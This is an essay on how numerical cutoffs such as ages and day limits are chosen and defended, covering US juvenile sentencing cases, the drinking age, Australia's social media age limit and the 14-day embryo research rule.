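In the late 1180s an English legal treatise known as *Glanvill* set out when an heir came of age. The heir to a knight's land came of age at 21, and the heir of a sokeman, a free tenant who owed no military service, at 15. A townsman's son came of age at whatever age he could count money, measure cloth and manage the rest of his father's business. English law later extended the age of 21 to almost everybody, and the American colonies inherited it. The popular explanation is a later guess that a man needed until 21 to grow strong enough to fight in armour. It is plausible because the age of 21 originally went with military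 landholding.

The link between 18 and conscription is better documented. Congress lowered the draft age from 20 to 18 in 1942, campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and Georgia lowered its voting age to 18 the next year. Few states followed, but a coordination problem finally sped up the change. In 1970 the Supreme Court let Congress set a voting age of 18 for federal elections but not for state ones, so most states faced keeping two lists of voters. The states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment in 1971, just over three months after Congress proposed it.

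The amendment forbids states to deny the vote on account of age to citizens who are 18 or older, but it lets states set a lower voting age. No state had done so when U.S. Supreme Court justices surveyed state laws for *Thompson v. Oklahoma* (1988), a death-penalty case. So something besides the amendment procedure was keeping the voting age at 18, and it probably helped that 17-year-olds couldn't vote for a change.

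### Two defendants, two lines

People rarely argue for exceptions to the voting age, because a polling clerk has no power to let a mature 17-year-old vote. Criminal courts hear such arguments all the time, and a defendant facing the death penalty has every reason to make them.

William Wayne Thompson was 15 when he and three older people murdered his former brother-in-law. Four justices concluded that the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 16. Thompson's lawyers had asked for a line at 18, but the four declined to go further than his case required. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. She noted that both sides accepted some age below which the death penalty was never constitutional, but disagreed about where it was and who should choose it.

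A year later, *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989; text on FindLaw) joined the cases of two murderers, Kevin Stanford, who had killed at about 17 years and 4 months, and Heath Wilkins, who had killed at about 16 years and 6 months. Wilkins asked the Court to protect everyone aged 16 or under from execution, while Stanford asked it to protect everyone aged 17 or under. Each proposed the lowest whole-year line that would save him. The Court refused both by five votes to four.

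Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in that case contains the best argument against using an age limit in capital cases. Laws on driving, drinking and voting sort people "in gross", he wrote, because no state tests the maturity of each driver or voter. A criminal trial does examine the individual, and in a capital case the Constitution requires it to. The usual reason for a fixed age, that nobody has time to assess each person, therefore doesn't apply, since a capital jury may spend days hearing about one person's character. Anyone who still wants a fixed age has to argue that the jury's assessment is unreliable even after all that time.

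### Roper's case against the jury

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that argument 16 years later, in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). Christopher Simmons was seven months short of his 18th birthday when he and a 15-year-old friend broke into Shirley Crook's house in Missouri, bound her and threw her off a railway bridge to drown. He had planned the murder and told his friends they would get away with it because they were minors. The jury recommended the death penalty.

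Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had joined Scalia's opinion in 1989, now wrote for a majority of five that nobody should be executed for a crime committed before turning 18. He gave three reasons why people under 18 are generally less to blame than adults: they are more impulsive, they are more easily led and less able to leave bad surroundings, and their characters are still forming. These reasons don't single out 18, and they would also have supported instructing jurors to take youth seriously. Kennedy needed a further argument to get from "less to blame on average" to a rule with no exceptions.

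Kennedy argued that jurors' mistakes would go against young defendants. The details of a brutal murder could overwhelm any evidence of immaturity, and some jurors might even count youth as a reason for a harsher sentence. The prosecutor in Simmons's case had encouraged the jury to do so, asking, "Seventeen years old. Isn't that scary?" Kennedy also thought the question was too hard for experts, let alone jurors. Psychiatrists' diagnostic rules forbade them to diagnose antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18, because they could not reliably tell passing immaturity from a settled character. He concluded that jurors should not make a graver judgement when clinicians with tests and interviews held back from this one.

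Kennedy conceded that the differences between juveniles and adults don't vanish at 18 and that some 17-year-olds are more mature than some adults will ever be. His answer was essentially Holmes's, that a line has to go somewhere, and he chose 18 because society already used it for many purposes. The appendices to the opinion show that every state set the voting age at 18, but that Alabama and Nebraska required jurors to be 19, and Mississippi and Missouri required them to be 21. Missouri therefore barred 20-year-olds from juries while allowing death sentences for murders committed at 16.

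O'Connor, dissenting, called the new line "indefensibly arbitrary". It would spare some killers who were mature enough to deserve death, while still allowing the execution of some over 18 who were not. She contrasted it with the Court's ban, three years earlier, on executing people with an intellectual disability. People in that category have, by definition, impairments that make them less culpable, whereas a 17-year-old may or may not be immature. She also found no evidence that juries were unable to weigh youth. Scalia agreed, and added that courts already decided whether individual minors were mature enough to have an abortion without telling their parents. The American Psychological Association had argued in support of those minors in an earlier case, saying that 14- and 15-year-olds reason about moral dilemmas much as adults do, but it now took the opposite view of 17-year-old murderers.

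O'Connor's complaint about arbitrariness is strong only for mature 17-year-olds. *Roper* bars execution for crimes committed before 18 and leaves individual assessment in place for older offenders. Immature offenders of 18 or 19 lose nothing, because a jury still has to consider their youth, which is the procedure she wanted for everyone. For a mature 17-year-old, the mistake is a sentence of life in prison instead of death. Someone who thinks wrongful executions are much worse than excessive mercy can accept many such mistakes.

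She was right about the evidence, though. The majority's evidence was one prosecutor's speech and a plausible theory of how jurors think. Scalia noted that offenders under 18 received 123 of the 3,599 death sentences passed between 1990 and 2003, and took the low number as a sign that juries did weigh youth. It might equally reflect how few young people commit capital murders. Settling the matter would require knowing how often prosecutors asked juries for death in such cases and how mature those defendants were, and neither side had that information.

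O'Connor also wrote that if she were a legislator, she would be inclined to vote for a minimum age of 18, the same age the majority chose. She objected to five judges imposing it on states that had chosen otherwise.

A law with an age cutoff must also specify when to measure a person's age. In 1930 a British parliamentary committee recommended that nobody under 21 should hang. Parliament chose 18 in 1933, based on the prisoner's age on the day of sentence, and in 1948 switched to the age at the time of the offence. Under the 1933 rule, Simmons would have been eligible for execution because he had turned 18 before his trial. A prosecutor with a 17-year-old defendant would also have had a reason to delay the case.

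### Past eighteen

In its next rulings on young offenders, the Supreme Court kept the cutoff at 18 but extended the protection to less severe punishments. In 2010 it banned life without parole for people under 18 who had not killed anyone. In 2012 it banned mandatory life without parole for murderers under 18, so that judges could consider their youth. The argument was that if a 17-year-old was too immature to deserve death, the next harshest sentence was suspect too.

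Several state courts have since moved the age as well. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Mattis* (2024) involved two teenagers on either side of 18. In 2011 Sheldon Mattis handed a gun to Nyasani Watt and told him to "go handle that". Watt cycled up behind two young men and shot them, killing one. Watt was 17, so he could seek parole after 15 years. Mattis, who had not fired the gun, had turned 18 about eight months earlier and got life without parole.

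GBH's *Mass. high court bans life without parole for people under 21* (2024) reported that the court ruled, by four votes to three, that no one who killed at 18, 19 or 20 could be sentenced to life without parole. The court also rejected the prosecution's fallback proposal to allow the sentence after a hearing on the individual offender. Flaherty (2026), in *Between Juveniles and Adults*, describes the ruling as the first time a state had categorically banned life without parole for people over 17. LeBlanc, in *Massachusetts high court rules younger adults cannot be sentenced to life without parole*, quotes one of Mattis's lawyers, who argued that 18-year-olds are more like 17-year-olds than 35-year-olds. That is surely true, but 21-year-olds are also more like 20-year-olds than 35-year-olds. A 21-year-old who hands a gun to a 20-year-old is now just over the age line, as Mattis was before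 the ruling.

Michigan raised the minimum age for mandatory life without parole to 21 in two steps, by reasoning close to Rizzo and Whitman's "sorites with precedent". In *People v. Parks* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court found no meaningful neurological distinction between 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, and barred the mandatory sentence for 18-year-olds. In *People v. Taylor* (2025), it found that 19- and 20-year-olds share the relevant features of 18-year-olds, and extended the rule to them. Ferguson's *Mich. Justices Bar Mandatory Life Terms For 19-, 20-Year-Olds* (2025) reports that the dissenters warned against reshaping the law with a "parade of neuroscientific studies". They had reason to ask how far the rule would extend. According to the State Bar of Michigan (2025), the research behind *Parks* covered people up to the age of 25, and the court stopped at 18 because Parks was 18.

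Michigan's rule is weaker than the one in Massachusetts because a judge can still impose life without parole on someone under 21, but the prosecutor has to overcome a presumption against it with clear and convincing evidence. Such a presumption is one of the two devices that Rizzo and Whitman discuss for strengthening an arbitrary number. Here it protects the individual offender well, but it did not stop the age from moving.

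The rulings that set or tested an age can be laid side by side:

| Case | Punishment at issue | Defendants' ages | Protected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thompson* (1988) | Death | 15 | Under 16 |
| *Stanford* (1989) | Death | 16 and 17 | Under 16, no change |
| *Roper* (2005) | Death | 17 | Under 18 |
| *Parks*, Michigan (2022) | Mandatory life without parole | 18 | Under 19 |
| *Mattis*, Massachusetts (2024) | Any life without parole | 18 | Under 21 |
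| *Taylor*, Michigan (2025) | Mandatory life without parole | 19 and 20 | Under 21 |

In every successful case except *Mattis*, the new cutoff was one year above the oldest defendant's age. A court that ignored familiar numbers and gave each defendant just enough to win would have produced the same results in those cases, even though the line appears to jump between familiar ages, from 16 to 18 to 21. *Roper* may have skipped 17 as much because Simmons was 17 as because 18 was a familiar line, although Kennedy gave the familiarity of 18 as his reason.

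That leaves *Mattis* as the best test. The Massachusetts judges could have stopped at 19, as Michigan had done, but they went to 21. They said the evidence and the trial judge's findings covered only offenders aged 18 to 20. Yet the evidence mentioned people as old as 24, Mattis himself had originally argued for everyone under 22, and the judges had named the age range in their order sending the case back for findings. They had therefore settled on about 21 before the findings came in. Washington, the first state to make such a change, also protected people up to 20, in 2021, according to *Michigan's High Court Is Charting a Course Against Punitive Excess* (2025). Michigan's unfamiliar line at the 19th birthday lasted less than three years, as Schelling would predict of a negotiator who retreats from 50 per cent to 49. There are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that age lines tend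 to move in jumps rather than a year at a time.

Whether the line at 21 holds will depend on how courts treat defendants who killed at that age. A Michigan appeals court rejected one such defendant's challenge in 2023, and the state's highest court declined to hear his case, but that was before *Taylor*, when even 19-year-olds were losing. The next defendant can cite the same brain research. The court can cite the trial judge's finding in *Mattis* that people aged 18 to 20 react in emotional situations more like 16- and 17-year-olds than like people 21 and over. It can also point out that 21 is a long-established and well-known cutoff.

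These cases suggest that a numerical cutoff holds up best against pleading when the person who hears the plea has no power to change the number. A Florida patrolman can let one driver off without changing the speed limit, and a polling clerk can't make an exception at all. But a constitutional court can move the line for everyone when it decides the case of one sympathetic defendant.

### Deaths around the twenty-first birthday

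Many American states lowered their drinking ages to 18, 19 or 20 in the early 1970s, after the voting age fell. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21, and by 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21. People can legally drink from the day they turn 21 but are otherwise almost the same as the day before, so researchers can measure the law's effects by comparing people just under 21 with people just over it.

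In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) used a method called regression discontinuity to compare young adults just under 21 with those just over it. Drinking and death rates change gradually with age anyway, so the method fits a trend on each side of the 21st birthday and measures the gap between the two trends at the birthday. People a few weeks apart in age are about equally mature, so a sudden gap points to something that changes on the day itself.

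The number of days on which people drank rose by 21 per cent at the 21st birthday, and the death rate rose by 9 per cent. The working-paper version of *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* reports that deaths from motor vehicle accidents rose by 14 per cent, deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes by 30 per cent, and suicides by 15 per cent. Dividing 9 by 21 gives the researchers' estimate that a 10 per cent increase in drinking days raises deaths by 4.3 per cent. This estimate assumes that the extra deaths come from the extra drinking days, but turning 21 may also change how much people drink at a sitting and where they drink. Federal law also lets licensed dealers sell handguns to people once they turn 21, so alcohol may not account for all of the rise in suicides.

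The same figures show that many people ignore the law. If drinking days rise by 21 per cent at the 21st birthday, people just under 21 drink on about 83 days for every 100 on which people just over 21 do. The cutoff still prevents some drinking and some deaths, so a limit can achieve much of its purpose even when most people break it.

None of this shows that 21 is the right age. The gap appears at 21 because the law changes there, and a drinking age of 19 would probably produce a gap at 19. Canada provides a partial check, since its provinces set the drinking age at 18 or 19. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman found in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* that the Canadian limits also reduce deaths among young men. The effect is much smaller among women, apparently because the limits curb extreme drinking only among men.

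In 2008 a group of American college presidents argued that drinking between 18 and 20 would be less dangerous if it were legal. The jump in deaths at 21 counts against this, since legal access made drinking more deadly, at least at first. They could reply that people drink recklessly at 21 because the law kept them from learning earlier, and a comparison across one birthday can't rule that out. Carpenter and Dobkin point out that deaths from external causes, such as accidents and suicides, peak at about 21. This peak is weak support for setting the limit there, because the limit itself adds deaths just after that birthday and may have helped create the peak. Choosing between 18, 19 and 21 would require knowing how many deaths a higher age prevents for good and how many it only postpones, and weighing those lives against the freedom of millions of young adults to have a drink.

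### When nobody knows the birthday

Age limits are very easy to apply once somebody has chosen the age, but choosing it can take a lot of work. *Mattis* involved three days of hearings and evidence from four expert witnesses, went back to a lower court twice, and was decided more than ten years after the conviction. To apply the result, a court only has to subtract the birth date from the offence date.

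A birth date is unusually good evidence of age because an official normally records it long before anyone has a reason to lie about it. People also can't change their age the way a Kentucky lender could change the length of a loan. They can borrow an older friend's ID, which works better on a website than in a bar, or time their actions around a birthday, as Simmons tried to do, although he was wrong about the law.

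Applying an age limit depends on having a record of when someone was born. Many young asylum seekers arrive in Europe without papers, some because nobody registered their birth. In England, a child under 18 who arrives alone goes into a local council's care, while an adult goes into the ordinary asylum system. When officials doubt someone's age, social workers interview the person about their family, schooling and journey, and judge whether the story fits how they look and behave. This is the kind of individual judgement that the age limit was supposed to replace.

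In 2009 the UK Supreme Court heard the cases of two young asylum seekers whom London councils had judged to be adults. The councils argued that the decision belonged to their social workers, as long as it was reasonable. The court held instead that whether someone is under 18 is a question of fact with a right answer, which judges must decide if the parties can't agree. The difficulty was the reverse of Rudy Stanko's in Montana, since everyone knew the limit but nobody could establish the young people's ages.

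Medical tests don't remove the doubt, since teeth and bones mature at different rates in different people. Suppose, for illustration, that an X-ray can place someone's age to within two years either way. An estimate of 18 and a half then fits anyone from 16 and a half to 20 and a half, and an official has to decide which mistake is worse, housing a child among adults or an adult among children. Under British policy, border officials immediately treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if their appearance and behaviour very strongly suggest that they are significantly over 18. The legal cutoff is still 18, but officials use a second, vaguer one some way above it, much as German police do with speed cameras.

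## Minimum ages for social media

Social media companies have age limits, as bars do, but for most of their history they checked users' ages only by asking them to type in a date of birth when they signed up. These limits show what happens to an age cutoff when there is no easy and reliable way to check it. The two main minimum ages are 13, which comes from an American privacy law, and 16, which has applied in Australia since 10 December 2025.

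### How 13 spread

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, surveyed more than 200 children's websites and reported that very few posted a privacy policy or asked parents before collecting children's personal information. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) the same year. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, but it doesn't forbid children to use any site or service. Congress chose 13 before Facebook existed, so the number can't have been a judgment about the right age to join it.

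*How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (Jargon, 2022) describes how Congress arrived at 13. Edward Markey, the congressman behind the bill, had first defined a child as anyone under 16. E-commerce companies opposed this because they didn't want to lose teenage customers. Civil liberties groups also opposed it, fearing that teenagers who needed a parent's permission could not look up birth control or get help with abuse at home. Markey later said he had known 13 was too young, but "it was the best I could do".

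Lawmakers who retreated from 16 could have stopped at 15 or 14, but they made the kind of retreat Schelling described, to a line already used in regulating advertising to children. Lee Peeler, an FTC official who helped write the law, told Jargon that "under 12" had been a rule of thumb in that field since the 1970s. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions* put the traditional line a year higher, grouping 12-year-olds with younger children. Peeler also mentioned research showing that children aged 8 to 12 could tell advertisements from other content. Taken alone, that research would support a line at about 8, so precedent probably mattered more.

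Getting a parent's consent takes a lot of work, so most services said that users must be at least 13. Under COPPA, companies with a general audience were liable only if they actually knew that a user was younger, so a company that only asked for a date of birth faced less legal risk than one that investigated further. Harvard researchers who interviewed American families over five years found that most parents thought the age limit was a safety warning and didn't know it concerned privacy.

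The same minimum age appeared in countries where COPPA was not the local law. Australia had no minimum age of its own in 2024, but the platforms largely barred under-13s there too, according to The Star's *Australian children able to bypass age limit set by social media platforms* (2025). Much of this spread came from American companies and American law rather than from 13 becoming a focal point around the world. A few American companies ran most of the services and preferred one sign-up page, and the FTC considers American services bound by COPPA even when the child lives abroad.

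European governments had more choice, and they chose different ages. The European Union's 2018 data-protection regulation set 16 as the age at which a child can consent to an online service using their data, but let each country set a lower age, down to 13. Countries ended up using 13, 14, 15 and 16. The law made 13 prominent as the minimum and 16 as the default, but neither was prominent enough to get governments that wanted different things to agree.

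The minimum age of 13 did little to keep younger children off social media. The Star reports that 80 per cent of Australian children aged 8 to 12 used it in 2024. Some did so legitimately, since YouTube allowed younger children on a parent's family account, but every service in the regulator's study relied on users to state their own age when they signed up. The minimum still stayed at 13, and campaigners failed to raise it when the FTC updated the COPPA rules in 2013. It may have lasted partly because it restricted children and companies so little that neither had much reason to fight it.

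### Sixteen, and reasonable steps

Australia's choice of 16 is an example of coordination. South Australia had drafted a law with a minimum age of 14. In November 2024 the leaders of every state and territory backed a national minimum of 16, although Tasmania preferred 14.

Australia's law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts, but they and their parents face no penalty. A parent can't consent on a child's behalf, which removes the most obvious way to seek an exception. The law covers only accounts, so a 15-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

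The minimum age is a rule, but the platforms' duty to take "reasonable steps" is a standard, like Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, looks at everything a platform does as a whole. *Is Australian social media age gating working*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the regulator's explanation that the duty concerns "systems and processes, not individual accounts". One 15-year-old with an account therefore doesn't prove a breach, whereas a bartender who serves one 17-year-old has broken the law. So a platform has to guess how many mistakes are too many. Which platforms the law covers is also partly a matter of judgement. Before the law took effect, the regulator named ten services that it thought were covered, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and Reddit, but only a court can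 settle a dispute about one of them.

Self-declared age alone is not enough, so platforms have three main ways to check a user's age. They can ask for a document, which gives an exact date of birth but may belong to somebody else. Australian law does not let them make government ID the only option, because many people didn't want to give it to social media companies. Platforms can also use facial age estimation, in which software trained on faces of known age estimates a user's age from their face. Or they can infer age from behaviour, such as when somebody is online and who their friends are.

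The last two methods are least reliable for people close to 16, the group for whom enforcing the law most depends on them. In early tests on school pupils for a government trial in 2025, face-scanning software came within 18 months of the right age in only 85 per cent of cases. That would be accurate enough to tell a 9-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

Take an invented estimator that is wrong by one year on average. Suppose it is as likely to guess too high as too low, that its errors follow a bell curve, and that the people in each age group have birthdays spread evenly through the year. Its results can be worked out for two pass marks:

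| True age | Pass if the mark is 16 | Pass if the mark is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3% | under 1% |
| 14 | 12% | under 1% |
| 15 | 35% | 3% |
| 16 | 65% | 12% |
| 17 | 88% | 35% |

If age-estimation software admits anyone who looks at least 16, it lets in 35 per cent of 15-year-olds and stops 12 per cent of 17-year-olds, who are entitled to an account. A platform can keep out nearly all 15-year-olds by requiring users to look at least 18, but the software then also stops 65 per cent of 17-year-olds and 88 per cent of 16-year-olds, who have to prove their age in some other way.

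Repeated attempts make the check less reliable. Someone aged fifteen and a half has about a 34 per cent chance of passing the lower mark in one try, and a 72 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because the face is the same each time, but better lighting or some make-up may change the result.

### The first year

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had deactivated about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or abandoned, and the total is a poor measure of how many children left.

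A survey for eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is much more useful because the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, answered it shortly before or around the start of the law and again about three months after it. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. About 70 per cent of the children who had an account beforehand still had one. The share who had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

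The survey had no comparison group of children outside Australia. The children were also a few months older the second time, and children tend to open accounts as they get older, so the law's effect on accounts may have been slightly larger than the observed fall.

Other surveys gave similarly poor results. The News International's *Australia's teen social media ban fails, 85% still online* (2026) describes a British Medical Journal study of 408 teenagers, in which 85 per cent of those aged 12 to 15 were still using the platforms after three months. Such figures include children who legally watch videos without an account, though critics often quote them as the share of children defying the ban. The figures for accounts are the fairer test, and they are also poor.

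### Why the accounts survived

The estimators' errors do not seem to be the main reason the remaining account holders kept their accounts. Of these children, 50.2 per cent told eSafety that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1 per cent said their account already listed them as 16 or over. Only 18.2 per cent said that a check had got their age wrong, and 7.4 per cent had used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. Children could give more than one answer.

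Some of the false ages may be left over from the old limit. A 10-year-old who claimed to be 13 in 2022, to get past the COPPA minimum, would have been 13 when Australia's law took effect, but 16 according to the platform's records. A platform that relied on those records would not check the user's age.

The survey therefore suggests that the law failed early on more because platforms didn't check ages than because they estimated them badly. Verification is easy to sustain only if whoever does the checking loses little by it. A bartender who turns away an underage customer loses one sale, but can lose the job by serving them. A platform that checks thoroughly loses a large group of users, along with some adults who won't bother to complete the process, and until a court rules on "reasonable steps" it can't be sure that doing less is illegal.

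The estimates still might not work if every platform used them. Children who never face a check can't report that it was wrong, so errors would matter more as checking spread. In a survey by the data company Pureprofile, reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31 per cent of children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. The invented estimator would pass a far smaller share, even if every child were 15. Repeated tries and tricks could explain some of the gap. The group was also small, because the 1,025 respondents in Pureprofile's *Australia's Under-16s Social Media Ban* (2026) included parents, teachers and older adolescents. The children also answered with their parents' help. But if the result is roughly right, universal face scans would leave many under-16s with accounts.

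### Is a leaky limit worth having?

Australia's government has compared its law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The American drinking age saves lives even though many people under 21 drink anyway. Australia's law could likewise do some good, even though for every 100 children who had an account before it, 80 still had one after three months.

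Carpenter and Dobkin showed that deaths rise at the 21st birthday in the United States, but nobody has yet shown a similar change in harm in Australia. Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4 per cent said that the restrictions had not affected them. eSafety considers it too early to judge, which is reasonable when most account holders had kept their accounts. A better test would repeat the American comparison at the 16th birthday, but it would need a version of the law that changed children's use of social media at that age.

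Supporters have stronger evidence on what families expect of one another. Many parents who would like to keep a child off social media give in because everyone else's child is on it, so a shared minimum age might help them hold out together. The share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, much more than actual use fell. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allow fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. The announced minimum age seems to have changed beliefs before it changed much behaviour, which is how coordination ought to start. But these beliefs may not last if children can see that their friends are still online.

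Critics can point out that, in the same survey, the share of children using social media without their parents' knowledge rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent of child users. Some parents may have given the answer they thought was expected in a government survey. But if more children really are hiding their use, they may also be slower to ask for help when something goes wrong.

### Fines, courts and copies

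The government responded to the poor results with a bill in June that proposed to double the maximum fine for platforms to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In October the communications minister said the regulator was using its powers to prepare a case. The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) gives the maximum fine as A$99 million, but in early November, almost 11 months after the law took effect, the government was still preparing its lawsuit.

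By then the law was before Australia's High Court. Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, argued that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer said the burden on young people's speech was out of proportion to the benefit. Stephen Lloyd, for the government, called the burden modest, partly because children can still see some content without an account. He said it was unclear whether the technology or the platforms were to blame for the low compliance. Low compliance helps both sides' arguments, since a law that stops few children restricts little speech but also prevents little harm. The judges had not ruled when the hearing ended on 4 November.

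The case also shows that age limits have an advantage over most other cutoffs, because the people they restrict soon outgrow them. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that two 15-year-olds were among the original plaintiffs. They left the case because they might have had to pay legal costs, and one of them, Noah Jones, had turned 16 by the time of the hearing. He still opposed the law, but many others will presumably lose interest once they turn 16.

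Other governments have followed Australia in setting a higher minimum age, but not all have chosen 16. Greece has banned social media for under-15s. In late 2025, Denmark's government announced a plan for a minimum age of 15, with parents able to give permission from 13, and Malaysia's government announced a plan for a minimum of 16. Governments have little reason to agree on one age, because a platform can apply a different minimum in each country, just as bars on either side of a border can have different drinking ages.

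## The 14-day limit on embryo research

Most countries that regulate research on human embryos forbid scientists to grow an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* found a version of this limit in almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research. For about three decades, nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to break the limit. That changed in 2016, which makes the limit a rare example of a cutoff that began to constrain research only decades after it was set.

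Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that forms at about 15 days, when the embryo's cells begin to separate into the layers that build the body. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, whether or not anyone can see it. Time in storage doesn't count toward the 14 days. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law, points out in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) that this is strictly a primitive-streak rule, with 14 days as the latest possible date.

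An embryo's development can therefore shorten the permitted time but never lengthen it. Research must stop when the primitive streak appears, even if that happens before day 14, and it can't continue into a fifteenth day even if no streak has formed.

### How the committee reached 14

The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Four years later the British government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. An American government advisory board had already proposed the 14-day limit in 1979, when keeping embryos alive was still a challenge and 14 days seemed like plenty, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*. The United States never wrote the limit into law, though the Baker Institute (2022) notes that scientists still use it as a guide.

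Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reconstructed the British decision from government files and interviews. At a meeting in November 1983 the members had in front of them a tally of letters from the public. Eight supported IVF, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The members had already agreed that the question of when life begins was "a matter of belief as much as science", so they were looking for a limit that people with different beliefs could accept. They and the bodies that advised them considered several:

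| Possible limit | Reason for stopping there |
|---|---|
| 5–6 days | Implantation in the womb begins |
| 11–12 days | Implantation ends |
| 14 days | The primitive streak is about to form |
| 17 days | Early neural development begins |
| A few days before day 22 or 23 | The central nervous system begins to form |

The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, and a chief inspector at the Home Office suggested 20. In December the committee chose 14, which some members said scientists already considered reasonable. The primitive streak gave them a justification, because until it forms an embryo can still become twins or fail to become anyone, so there is not yet a definite individual. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, thought this argument had persuaded most members. Seven of the 16 still dissented over embryo research.

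This moral argument is not very strong. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* calls it an odd basis for such an important rule, since an embryo used only for research will never become an individual. The article also says that many people mistake the primitive streak for the start of the nervous system, which forms later.

That mistake may have helped the limit last. Rizzo and Whitman suspected that a stopping point holds better if people can see a reason for it. In this case, people see several reasons, some of them wrong, for stopping at about the same day. Montgomery makes a similar point about Parliament, where members can vote for the same limit for incompatible reasons.

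### "Everyone can count up to 14"

If the primitive streak was the justification, the committee could have used it alone, without a number. Warnock explained in a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague why that would have been "no good". The members needed a limit they could count in days, because another scientist might claim that a different point in development mattered more, or somebody might say that a particular embryo was developing late.

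In 2017, Warnock added that a limit based on development would have required a separate investigation, with experts, for every accusation. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and a regulator can inspect the laboratory's records. She accepted that the number was partly arbitrary, because it could have been slightly different. This is close to Holmes's defence of Kentucky's five-year line, but Warnock gives a better reason than Holmes did for having a number at all.

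The 14-day limit was also stricter than Warnock's own view required. Croft wrote in a 1983 memo that Warnock had privately said she had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, but recognised that public feeling required some controls.

### Thirty years without a test

Parliament debated the committee's report for six years before passing the 1990 Act. The limit made the bill easier to defend. When members raised the prospect of experiments on embryos that could feel pain, ministers could answer that the vote concerned only research in the first two weeks.

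The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which can license research up to day 14 but cannot allow a fifteenth day, however valuable the experiment. Montgomery thinks the courts have little or no say either. A scientist who wants an exception has to persuade Parliament to change the law for everyone. The limit is therefore much better protected from pleas for exceptions than the age limits in American murder cases, which a court could change while deciding one defendant's appeal.

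For most of its history, the limit did not restrict scientists in practice. Warnock wrote that before 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and that most had lasted only three to five. Blackshaw (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, says that researchers were satisfied with 14 days because it was far beyond what they could do. Other governments could adopt the limit just as easily, since it reassured the public without restricting their own scientists. Highfield, in *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab?*, counts 12 countries with the limit in law, and others have it in guidelines.

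Thirty years of perfect obedience are therefore almost no evidence that the limit was strong, just as drivers' obedience to a speed limit of 300 miles per hour would be almost no evidence that that limit was strong. Parliament loosened other parts of the law in that time. In 2001 it widened the purposes for which scientists could use embryos, and in 2008 it amended the Act more broadly. It kept the 14-day limit, probably because nobody yet had much to gain from changing it.

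The committee had anticipated this problem. One of its background papers warned that supporters of research tended to base cutoffs on how long an embryo could survive in the laboratory, and that a breakthrough could overturn such a cutoff. Croft later said that the members didn't want to defend the 14-day limit on those grounds, because "some clever person" might then keep an embryo alive for 21 days.

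### Two laboratories reach the limit

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, according to *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape*, though some accounts say 14. In *Using human embryos in research*, Winter quotes the Cambridge team as saying they stopped at day 13 because of the international limit.

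The Cambridge scientists would have committed a crime if they had continued much longer. The Rockefeller scientists had only national guidelines to follow, but they stopped too. The limit therefore held the first time it constrained research, even where no statute enforced it. However, both teams were prominent and about to publish, so they had more to lose from breaking the limit than an obscure laboratory would.

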